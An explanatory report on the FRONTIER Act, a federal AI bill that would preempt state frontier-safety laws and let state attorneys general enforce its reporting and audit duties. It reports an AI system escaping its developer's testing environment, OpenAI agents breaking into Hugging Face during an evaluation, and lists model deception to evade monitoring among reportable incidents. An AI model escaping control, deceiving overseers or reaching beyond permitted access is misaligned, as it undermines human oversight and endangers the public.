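# Letting state attorneys general enforce a preemptive federal AI standard

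## What the proposal is and how it entered the AI debate

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Several states have passed AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a general one. Under one proposal, Congress would set a single national rule for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and states could no longer keep different rules on the same subject. In return, state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, would gain the power to sue companies that break the federal rule.

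The most complete version of this proposal for AI is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The usual precedent is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which restricts the personal information websites may collect from children under 13. COPPA preempts inconsistent state law and lets state attorneys general sue to enforce it.

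### Floors, ceilings and enforcers

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It is express when the federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides. If the statute has no such provision, courts have to infer preemption, for instance because a company could not obey both the federal and the state rule.

How much power states keep depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since most employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour and a state may require more. Congress set a ceiling for nutrition labels in 1990, when it barred states from requiring labels that differ from the federal format, so a cereal maker can print one box for the whole country. The AI proposal sets a ceiling for the subjects it covers. A state that considered the federal audit rule too weak could not add a stricter one for the same developers.

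Congress decides separately who enforces the rule, and it could pair a ceiling with federal enforcement alone. State attorneys general mostly sue under state statutes, especially consumer protection laws, and they generally need authority from Congress to sue under a federal regulatory statute. When Congress grants that authority and federal officials keep their own power to sue, the arrangement is called concurrent enforcement. In the AI proposal, the power to enforce the federal statute compensates attorneys general for losing their states' own frontier AI statutes.

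Supporters call all this cooperative federalism, in which the federal government sets a standard and states help carry it out or enforce it. The term covers very different arrangements. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, cites both COPPA and the Clean Air Act as examples. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency sets limits for pollutants such as ozone in outdoor air. Each state then writes its own plan for meeting them, deciding which power plants and factories must cut emissions and by how much. The agency reviews the plan and can impose a federal one if the state's falls short. States may also set stricter requirements than the federal ones for most factories and power plants.

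Under COPPA, the Federal Trade Commission writes the children's privacy rule, and a state attorney general can act upon believing that a company has broken it. The AI bills follow this model. In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the rules, while state attorneys general may receive reports and seek penalties. This gives states far less say over the substance of the rules than the comparison to the Clean Air Act suggests.

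### Why Congress can invite state officers but not order them

Congress could not require state attorneys general to enforce the standard. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Brady Act requirement that local sheriffs and police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the federal government may not command state officers to administer or enforce a federal regulatory program. He reasoned partly that such commands let Congress create programs without paying for them, and that local voters may blame the sheriff for burdens Congress chose.

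Inviting state attorneys general to enforce a federal statute avoids the problem, because one who sues has chosen to spend the state's money that way and, in most states, answers to voters for the choice at the next election. The FRONTIER Act therefore includes an opt-in, through which an attorney general chooses to receive federal reports and gains the power to sue. The drawback is uneven coverage, since Congress cannot make any particular state join or make one that has joined bring a case.

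The same doctrine applies to the ceiling. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because the law gave orders to state legislatures and did not regulate private parties. A valid preemption clause must regulate private parties, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them a right to act free of certain state rules. A statute that imposes federal duties on AI developers and shields them from additional state duties easily meets that requirement. A ban on state AI laws with no federal duties attached is more open to dispute, though its defenders could cite airline deregulation, in which Congress freed carriers from state rules on fares and the Court has upheld the result.

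### From a request in 2023 to a bill in 2026

In June 2023, 23 state attorneys general asked for concurrent enforcement authority in any federal regime governing AI. They made the request in a letter to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency then gathering views on AI accountability. They were not offering to give up state law in exchange, and 40 attorneys general quoted the request in a May 2025 letter to Congress opposing a ban on state AI laws.

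Congress had meanwhile considered combining federal preemption with state enforcement in privacy law. The American Privacy Rights Act, which Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers released in draft in April 2024, would have set one national rule for personal data and displaced most of the states' comprehensive privacy laws. State attorneys general could have sued under it alongside the Federal Trade Commission, and so, within limits, could individuals. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, led a group of colleagues who asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed. House leaders cancelled a committee vote that June, and the bill went no further. The AI bills kept its structure but dropped the individual lawsuits. Trahan's office, for example, names only the federal and state attorneys general as enforcers of the FRONTIER Act's penalties.

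In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a tax and spending package. This was the first big push for AI preemption, and it did not give state attorneys general a federal standard to enforce in return. Attorneys general, state lawmakers, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* recounts. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

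The moratorium would have removed state rules without putting a federal rule in their place, so developers would have had no new duties and attorneys general would have had no new statute to enforce. The later bills would provide both. They are also much narrower than the moratorium, which would have covered almost every kind of automated decision system, including software that screens job applicants or sets rents.

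The idea of a ban came back within months. In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Lawmakers were reportedly considering a ban on state AI laws as part of a military funding bill, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025). On November 25 the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter from 36 attorneys general opposing the ban. Of these, 32 represent states, including Louisiana and Utah as well as California and New York, and four represent territories or the District of Columbia.

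That letter shows broad opposition to a blanket ban, but it doesn't show how many of the signatories would accept a narrow ceiling that came with a power to sue. The signatories defended laws on matters such as deepfakes, scam calls, deceptive messages to voters and algorithms that set rents. Nearly all of these laws govern how people use AI, and the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave such laws alone. The signatories also urged Congress to work with the states on federal regulation.

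In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on a national AI policy framework. A president cannot void state statutes by order, so this one pressured states by directing the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from those whose AI laws the department judged onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. The White House followed in 2026 with a framework for legislation. Under that framework, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would lose authority over AI development but could still enforce laws of general applicability, such as consumer protection statutes, which apply to everyone and are not aimed at AI. Jung thought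 preemption would take a compromise between the parties, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), whose preemption of state laws would expire after three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Federal duties would replace the state ones, and state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal Attorney General. Few people were fully satisfied with the draft. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union called it a giveaway to the industry and gave it a "hard no" in a statement that the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged it the best federal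 attempt so far at governing frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The sponsors moved in that direction on preemption. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, carries over the frontier AI part of GAAIA and limits preemption to transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. The summary from Trahan's office defines that risk as a model materially contributing, in a single incident, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

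The duties rise with a company's size:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and undergo a yearly audit.
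- A very large frontier developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must in addition retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess how well the developer limits catastrophic risk.

Some people who had doubts about the draft supported the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about GAAIA. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and highlighted its narrower preemption.

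### The sponsors' case

Much of the argument is about uniformity. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the bill, warned in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, against falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Trahan's office also points to company size. California's AB 2013, one of the laws that GAAIA would have displaced, requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, while the federal scheme would put its reporting duties on frontier companies and spare startups.

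Houchin also said in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and that such events "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". This is an argument for a federal reporting duty, and it would hold equally well if Congress set a floor that states could exceed.

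Trahan's office argues that states should enforce the standard to provide redundancy, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". If the Justice Department lacked the staff for a case, or an administration didn't want to sue a favoured company, a state attorney general who had opted in and received the same audit reports could still sue. Federal capacity is thin. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which GAAIA would have put in charge of the safety regime, had a budget of $15 million a year, according to Trahan's office. The draft would have authorized $100 million.

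But letting more officials enforce a rule does not improve the rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Under Secretary could set the minimum content of a developer's risk plan or license the IVOs, and only the Secretary of Commerce could order a dangerous model off the market. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing and spending thresholds that bring a company under the Act, which would reduce the number of companies that states could sue under it. If federal officials wrote weak rules, state attorneys general would be enforcing those weak rules, and no state could fill the gap with its own frontier safety statute. Under GAAIA, the federal government could also intervene in a state's case at any time and freeze it, the Washington Examiner reported.

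### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. After its introduction, it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

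They would do so in a different Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, so a new version could plausibly find backers in either party. It is harder to guess how much state law it would displace.

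## How a state attorney general would enforce the federal standard

The FRONTIER Act has two nearly identical clauses that let states sue, one for its reporting duties and one for its rules on independent verification. The bill's text, available on LegiScan, sets out when a state may file and when it must wait, but leaves open several practical points, including who keeps the money.

### The duties a state could enforce

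The duties rise across the bill's three tiers of developer, and affiliated companies' revenue and AI spending count towards the two higher tiers. In every tier, the report on a new model is due by the time of release. A substantially changed model needs one too, and the developer must not knowingly mislead readers in it. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

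- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), including theft or tampering;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

GAAIA would have allowed 15 days for most incident reports, according to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The sponsors therefore moved to the stricter state deadline of 72 hours.

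The bill requires a large developer to follow its own risk plan, called a "frontier AI framework", which makes the company's promises in the plan enforceable. If a developer promised in its framework to run a cyberattack test on a new model before any internal use and then skipped the test, a state could sue without showing that anyone was harmed. The developer must also keep a current registration with the Under Secretary or pay $10,000 a day, which a state can sue to collect.

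A very large developer's IVO reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended fixes, but the bill does not plainly require it to make them. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) pointed out the same weakness in GAAIA, under which a developer could hire the auditor, open its records and then do nothing meaningful with the advice. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but breaking those rules is not on the list of breaches that carry a penalty. A state could therefore sue a developer more easily for denying its IVO access to records than for ignoring the IVO's warnings.

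The duties also start at different times. Frameworks and yearly audits would begin a year after enactment. The IVO requirement would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the IVO market will take years to set up, while the act would displace state laws immediately. In the first year, an attorney general could enforce little beyond the model reports and, once the Commerce Department has built a channel for them, the incident reports. The department would have 180 days to build that channel.

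### Opting in and getting the reports

The bill has two opt-ins, and a state could take either or both. One gives the state the incident reports and the power to sue over reporting duties. The other gives it IVO reports and referrals, and the power to sue over the verification rules.

Both opt-ins depend on federal regulations that may never be issued. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on frameworks and IVO licensing, but it only permits rules on the opt-ins and sets no deadline for them. Without those rules, a developer could argue that no attorney general had validly opted in and so none could sue. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would let one official cancel a power that Congress had granted, but the dispute could still take up much of the first case. Congress could avoid the problem by providing that a letter to the department is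 enough to opt in.

Once in, a state receives incident reports. It also receives large developers' summaries, normally quarterly, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. It sees only a redacted version of the yearly audit, because developers may black out trade secrets, security details and other sensitive material. Whether states get full IVO reports is less clear. One clause could give them the full reports, but another has the developer send them the redacted version, and only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can demand the unredacted text. A state that finds the redactions in an IVO report excessive can ask for a review by the Under Secretary, who must decide within 30 days.

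An IVO that finds a breach of the verification rules may refer it to the US Attorney General and to every state that has taken the second opt-in. Referral is mandatory when the IVO concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but it has no duty to alert the states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described GAAIA's mandatory referrals as going to the federal and state attorneys general.

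After such a referral, the Secretary can issue an emergency order suspending the model's development or use. A company that defies the order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully defies it faces up to ten years in prison. Only the US Attorney General can sue to enforce the order, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. States would therefore have no part in enforcing the bill's strongest remedy.

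States would also have few sources inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act leaves out GAAIA's protection for employees who report violations. Any member of the public may confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, and opted-in states would receive that report. But ARI notes that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation of the regime itself.

### Filing over a late report

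Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. The 72 hours run out on June 4, but the developer does not report the theft until July 4, 30 days late. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation:

30 days × $1 million a day = $30 million

That is a maximum, and the bill lists no factors for a judge to use in choosing a lower amount. $30 million is less than 0.6 percent of a very large developer's revenue over the preceding three years, but about 60 percent for a company that has only just passed the large tier's $50 million revenue test.

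GAAIA used the same daily formula, and the Future of Privacy Forum thought it might be less stringent than the state laws. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, and none of the three state laws clearly limits a continuing violation to $1 million a day. For a late report, though, the federal penalty could be much larger because it is counted by the day. If a court treated the whole delay as one violation of California's SB 53, the court could impose at most $1 million.

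The state would first need proof that the developer missed the 72-hour reporting deadline. An incident report must give the date of the incident, but it need not say when the developer first had grounds to believe the incident had occurred, which is when the 72 hours begin. An attorney general would therefore want emails and security logs before suing. COPPA's enforcement clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, expressly preserves the state-law powers of attorneys general to investigate, take sworn statements and compel documents. The FRONTIER Act neither removes those powers nor expressly preserves them, so a developer could challenge a state subpoena by arguing that state law authorizes inquiries only into breaches of state law. Once a suit was under way, ordinary court discovery should produce the documents.

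Before filing, the state attorney general must send written notice and a copy of the complaint to the US Attorney General and the Under Secretary. In a case about the verification rules, notice goes only to the US Attorney General. There is no waiting period, so the state could send notice on the morning it files. If notice before filing is not feasible, the state can send it at the time of filing. COPPA has the same rule, except that notice goes to the Federal Trade Commission.

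COPPA sends state cases to federal district court and covers venue and service of process. The FRONTIER Act does not specify a court for them, but a general federal statute gives federal district courts exclusive jurisdiction over suits for penalties under Acts of Congress, so the late-report case would almost certainly go there.

The larger difference is in what the state can win. Under COPPA, a state can sue on behalf of residents whose interests a practice has harmed or threatened, and it can seek damages and restitution for them as well as an injunction. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state can seek penalties and an injunction but not damages for residents, and the attorney general does not have to show that the violation affected them. That suits this kind of violation, since a resident of Ohio would struggle to prove what harm a month's delay in reporting a theft had caused.

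But the bill does not specify who receives the penalty. The Clean Water Act lets private citizens sue polluters for federal penalties, and that money goes to the US Treasury. Federal lawyers could argue for the same treatment here. A state that had paid for two years of litigation might then have to send the $30 million to the Treasury, so an attorney general with a tight budget would have less reason to bring the case.

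The bill also gives no state priority over the others. Every opted-in attorney general could sue over the same 30 days, and ten of them seeking the maximum would together demand $300 million. A court would have to decide whether the developer owes each state separately. The better reading is that it owes one penalty per violation, whoever collects it, because the cap applies to the violation and not to each plaintiff.

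### When the federal government steps in

If the Justice Department does nothing, the state litigates its case to the end and can win up to the full $30 million. The department may join the state's case and then argue any issue and appeal, as the Federal Trade Commission can under COPPA. Joining does not pause the case or give federal lawyers control of it.

The department can pause a state's case only by filing its own. If it sues before any state does, no state may sue that developer over the violations in the federal complaint while the federal case is pending. If a state sued first, the bill stays, or pauses, the part of the state's case that overlaps with the federal one, and the rest can go forward.

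The bar on new suits appears to contain a drafting error. In the reporting clause, the bar applies when the US Attorney General sues under the subparagraph that authorizes state suits, which would never happen. The matching clause on verification has the right cross-reference, and a court would probably read both clauses the same way.

COPPA bars new state suits while a federal case is pending, but it does not automatically stay existing ones, so a state that sues before the Federal Trade Commission does can continue its case. COPPA's bar is wider than the FRONTIER Act's in one respect, because it covers any violation of the regulation at issue, while the FRONTIER Act's covers only the violations in the federal complaint. The bar in the federal telemarketing statute is also limited to the violations in the complaint.

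If a state sues in August over the late report and the Justice Department files its own case in September, the state's claim stops. What happens next depends on how the federal case ends.

Suppose the department wins and the court sets a penalty of $12 million. The stay lasts only while the federal case is pending, and the bill does not specify what happens to the state's claim afterwards. The state would probably get nothing, because a court would already have set the penalty for those 30 days. If the department lost at trial, the developer would argue that the loss bound the state too.

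If the department instead settles for $500,000, whether the state can resume its case depends on the form of the settlement. The bill lifts the stay when the federal case is dismissed "without a binding resolution on the merits". A consent judgment, or a dismissal that prevents the department from suing again, would give the developer a strong argument that such a resolution exists. If the department withdrew its complaint but kept the right to refile, the state could resume. The bill gives the state no right to take part in the federal case, comment on the settlement or share the money, though the state could ask the judge for permission to intervene under the ordinary court rules.

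The bill is clearest about a federal case that fails on procedural grounds, for instance because the department sued in the wrong district. The stay lifts, and the state resumes its $30 million claim. A state that had not yet sued could now do so, but it might have less time left. A general federal statute sets a five-year limit on suits for penalties, and the FRONTIER Act does not pause that limit while the bar is in force. An attorney general with a good case therefore has a reason to file early, even when a federal suit seems likely.

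### Could a weak federal case block the states?

According to the Washington Examiner, a federal suit under GAAIA could "override" a state's case as well as freeze it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal suit would freeze the state's case on the overlapping violations, but whether it overrode that case would depend on the outcome of the federal one. Critics can reasonably fear that an administration friendly to a developer would file a weak case just to stop a state's stronger one. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Examiner that GAAIA would give large technology companies "the power to shape enforcement through the courts".

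The text of the FRONTIER Act gives this worry some support. The stay takes effect before any judge has looked at the strength of the federal case, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing that case. The bill also lacks two safeguards found in the Clean Water Act, under which a federal suit blocks a private one only if the government is "diligently prosecuting" it, and citizens who can't bring their own suit may join the federal one. Neglect of the federal case might even help the developer, because under the federal rules of procedure, a dismissal for the plaintiff's failure to pursue a case ordinarily counts as a ruling on the merits. The developer could then argue that the state's stay should never lift.

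However, an administration using this tactic would have to file a public complaint accusing the favoured company of breaking federal law. A complaint about the late report alone would leave the state free to sue over other breaches, such as a failure to follow the incident-response plan in the company's framework. To shut the state out completely, federal lawyers would have to allege every breach the state could, which would make a sham case harder to disguise. The more plausible danger is that they would file a full complaint and then settle it cheaply.

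There are also good reasons to let the federal government act first. Otherwise, one theft of model weights could produce dozens of suits and conflicting injunctions. The evidence might be classified, or the FBI might be pursuing the thief. The Justice Department can also demand unredacted IVO reports that states may never see. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more regulatory capacity and expertise than any state, and that only it can realistically handle complex national security work.

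But Bullock's argument is mainly about writing rules and overseeing auditors, and it applies less to a lawsuit over a missed deadline. He also doubts that the Commerce Department would make AI safety a priority under Secretary Howard Lutnick. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made a similar point about staffing, telling the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce it, GAAIA would be "just words on paper".

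The reasons for federal priority do not require an automatic stay, because judges can already pause one of two overlapping cases and can first check whether the other is progressing. If Congress kept the automatic stay, it could still answer most of the objection by adopting the Clean Water Act's diligence test and giving a state whose case is paused the right to be heard on any settlement.

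## Which state laws the federal standard would displace

The value of the power to sue depends on what a state gives up for it. California, New York and Illinois would lose the main parts of the frontier safety statutes they have passed. The other 47 states had no such statute by July 2026 and would lose only the freedom to pass one. Bullock thinks that freedom matters more than the existing statutes, because he expects states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026, as models become more capable and their dangers harder to deny.

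### GAAIA's ban on regulating model development

The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, which includes setting the aims of training, training the model, fine-tuning it (further training that adapts it to a purpose) and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that a state could not, for example, require companies to test their models before release.

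The draft would leave in place laws of general applicability and common-law claims, such as suits over negligence or defective products. It would also leave in place rules on what happens once a model is released, including how companies offer and use products built on it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists civil rights, workplace, copyright and consumer privacy laws among those that would remain in force.

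The ban would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, and any state statute still on the books would presumably become enforceable again. The federal duties on developers and the states' power to sue over them would lapse on the same day. Large developers would have a year to publish their risk frameworks, so states would give up their own laws for three years in return for about two years of enforceable frameworks. Trahan's office argues that the deadline would force Congress to stay engaged.

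### How broadly would courts read it?

Nobody disputes that GAAIA would displace the core of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's office says it would also displace California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. There is disagreement about which other state laws it would displace.

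"Specifically regulating" has no settled meaning, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase. Bullock reads it as narrower than "relating to" and broader than "expressly regulates", two phrases that courts already know. "Relating to" would reach any state law with a connection to AI. "Expressly regulates", the wording of the federal anti-spam statute, covers only laws that name the preempted subject in their text. Bullock therefore expects courts to judge a state law by its effect.

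One of his precedents is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk, and defended the ban as a rule about sales. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because it worked "as a command to slaughterhouses". If such bans were allowed, any state could regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked. By the same logic, a state could not avoid preemption under GAAIA by presenting a rule about training as a condition for selling chatbots.

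On this reading, Bullock argues, GAAIA would almost certainly also displace Colorado's SB 189 on automated decisions, some of California's privacy regulations, and Texas's TRAIGA, which among other things prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. It might also displace state chatbot laws if companies could realistically comply with them only by changing how they train a model.

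*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, objects that he keeps omitting the word "model". Most state AI laws regulate finished systems, and most companies that build those systems do not train their own models. Idaho's chatbot law, for instance, requires disclosures, protocols for users who mention suicide and safeguards for minors, all of which a company can provide through instructions to the chatbot, output filters, account settings and human review. Under TRAIGA, the Texas attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. The reply concedes that parts of AB 2013, and a California rule on using personal data to train decision tools, arguably regulate model development.

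The reply has the stronger argument on Idaho's law and most of Colorado's. The meat statute was also worded more broadly than GAAIA, as Bullock admits his precedents generally were. But the reply understates how common model development is under the draft, which treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result. A start-up that adapts a downloaded model into a companion chatbot would therefore be a developer. If a state barred such companies from training chatbots to encourage emotional dependence, the rule would govern a training objective, and GAAIA might well displace it.

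American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that developers fine-tune and update models after release, which makes it hard to say where development ends. A company that retrains a chatbot already in public use could call the work development of a new model, while a state could call it a change to a deployed product.

Bullock wrote that a ban limited to state laws on catastrophic risk auditing, transparency and incident reporting would be "a very reasonable compromise". The FRONTIER Act comes close to such a ban.

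### The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban

Section 9 of the bill, in the text that Trahan's office posted, would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- a developer's disclosures about catastrophic risk, including its safety practices and test results;
- outside audits and assessments of how a developer handles that risk, including any duty to obtain certification or give outsiders access to a model;
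- a developer's reports to government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

States could still pass general laws, regulate how people use and deploy AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

GAAIA would displace state laws on developing a model before its release, while the FRONTIER Act would displace those on catastrophic risk. AB 2013 requires summaries of training data, which concern development, so GAAIA would displace it. The law should survive the FRONTIER Act because the summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk.

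The change also leaves an opening for states to regulate safety directly. A state could not make a developer publish its test results, but the three areas don't stop it from ordering the developer to run the tests or from forbidding the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. The developer would probably argue that such a law obstructs the federal scheme. The Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a statute with an express preemption clause can also displace state law by implication. The outcome is uncertain, but the bill leaves states more room to regulate frontier safety than its sponsors suggest when they talk of a uniform national standard.

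State whistleblower laws should also survive, because the bill does not bar states from protecting employees who report violations. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the whistleblower protections in SB 53 and SB 315 go further than GAAIA's by requiring companies to give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

In other respects the FRONTIER Act's ban is harsher than GAAIA's. None of the ban, the federal duties or the states' power to sue expires, so states could regain the powers they lost only if Congress changed the law.

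California's SB 53 has required risk frameworks since January 2026. The ban on such state laws would start a year before the federal framework duty, so no law in the country would require a risk framework during that year. Congress could close the gap by delaying the ban until the federal duty begins.

The ban protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers that pass the computing threshold. A company with a small model designed for biology could fall below the threshold and have no federal duty to disclose the model's risks, and no state could impose one. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, more companies would escape the federal duties but still be protected from state ones.

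The table gives the likeliest result for each law under the two texts.

| State law | What it covers | Under GAAIA | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Risk frameworks, model reports and incident reports; Illinois adds outside audits | Core duties displaced | Core duties displaced; whistleblower protections survive |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Displaced, at least in part | Survives |
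| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated media | Partly displaced, according to Trahan's office | Survives |
| Texas TRAIGA | Bans on AI systems built for certain harmful purposes | Disputed | Survives |
| Colorado SB 189 | Automated decisions about individuals | Disputed; probably survives in large part | Survives |
| Chatbot laws such as Idaho's | Disclosures, suicide protocols and protection of minors | Probably survive unless they require retraining | Survive, with some doubt about incident reports |

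Chatbot laws are in doubt because the third area is not limited to catastrophic risk. California's SB 243, for example, will require companion chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An operator that also trains its own model could call this a duty to report safety incidents. The state would answer that the law regulates deployment, which the bill expressly allows, and that the bill labels the area "frontier AI incident reporting". The state should win, but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the area to catastrophic harm.

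### State laws that match the federal rule

A state might also argue that the word "new" in the FRONTIER Act's ban limits it to obligations adopted after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in force. That reading is hard to reconcile with the bar on enforcing state laws as well as adopting them. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office also names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the section targets.

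A more plausible argument is that an obligation is "new" only if federal law does not already impose it, so a state could keep a law that duplicates the federal requirement. COPPA raises a similar question because it bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with its own treatment of the same conduct, and courts have had to decide whether a matching state law is inconsistent.

In *Jones v. Google* (2023), children suing through their parents alleged that Google and the owners of several YouTube channels had tracked their viewing without parental consent to target advertisements. COPPA does not let individuals sue, so the families relied on state privacy and consumer protection law. A federal district court dismissed the case as preempted. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a state law forbidding the same conduct as COPPA is not inconsistent with it, even if the state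 offers a remedy that COPPA lacks. The Federal Trade Commission supported that view.

If courts read the FRONTIER Act the same way, California could still use SB 53 against a developer that never reported that a model had deceived it to evade its monitoring. Both laws make such deception reportable if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and SB 53 gives the developer longer to report it, so California would require nothing beyond what the federal act does. Suing under SB 53 rather than the federal act would also remove the doubt about who keeps the penalty money, and a federal lawsuit would not automatically pause the case, because the bill's stay applies only to state suits brought under the federal act.

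Developers would object that this preserves much of what the sponsors meant to displace, and a court might agree. But the sponsors chose the word "new" and could easily delete it. GAAIA, by contrast, would preempt a state law "specifically regulating" model development even if it copied the federal rule exactly.

### The suits against OpenAI

The exemption for general laws matters because attorneys general already use such laws against AI companies. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted in suicide or failed to discourage it.

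State consumer protection laws typically allow claims against companies that misrepresent a product's safety, whether the product is a car, a toy or a chatbot. Neither federal text would block such claims. OpenAI could argue that an order to make ChatGPT safer would force it to retrain its models, but both texts exempt general laws regardless of what a company must do to comply.

California's own suit, filed on November 16, is harder to classify. It concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the company was testing a model before release, GAAIA would class the testing as development.

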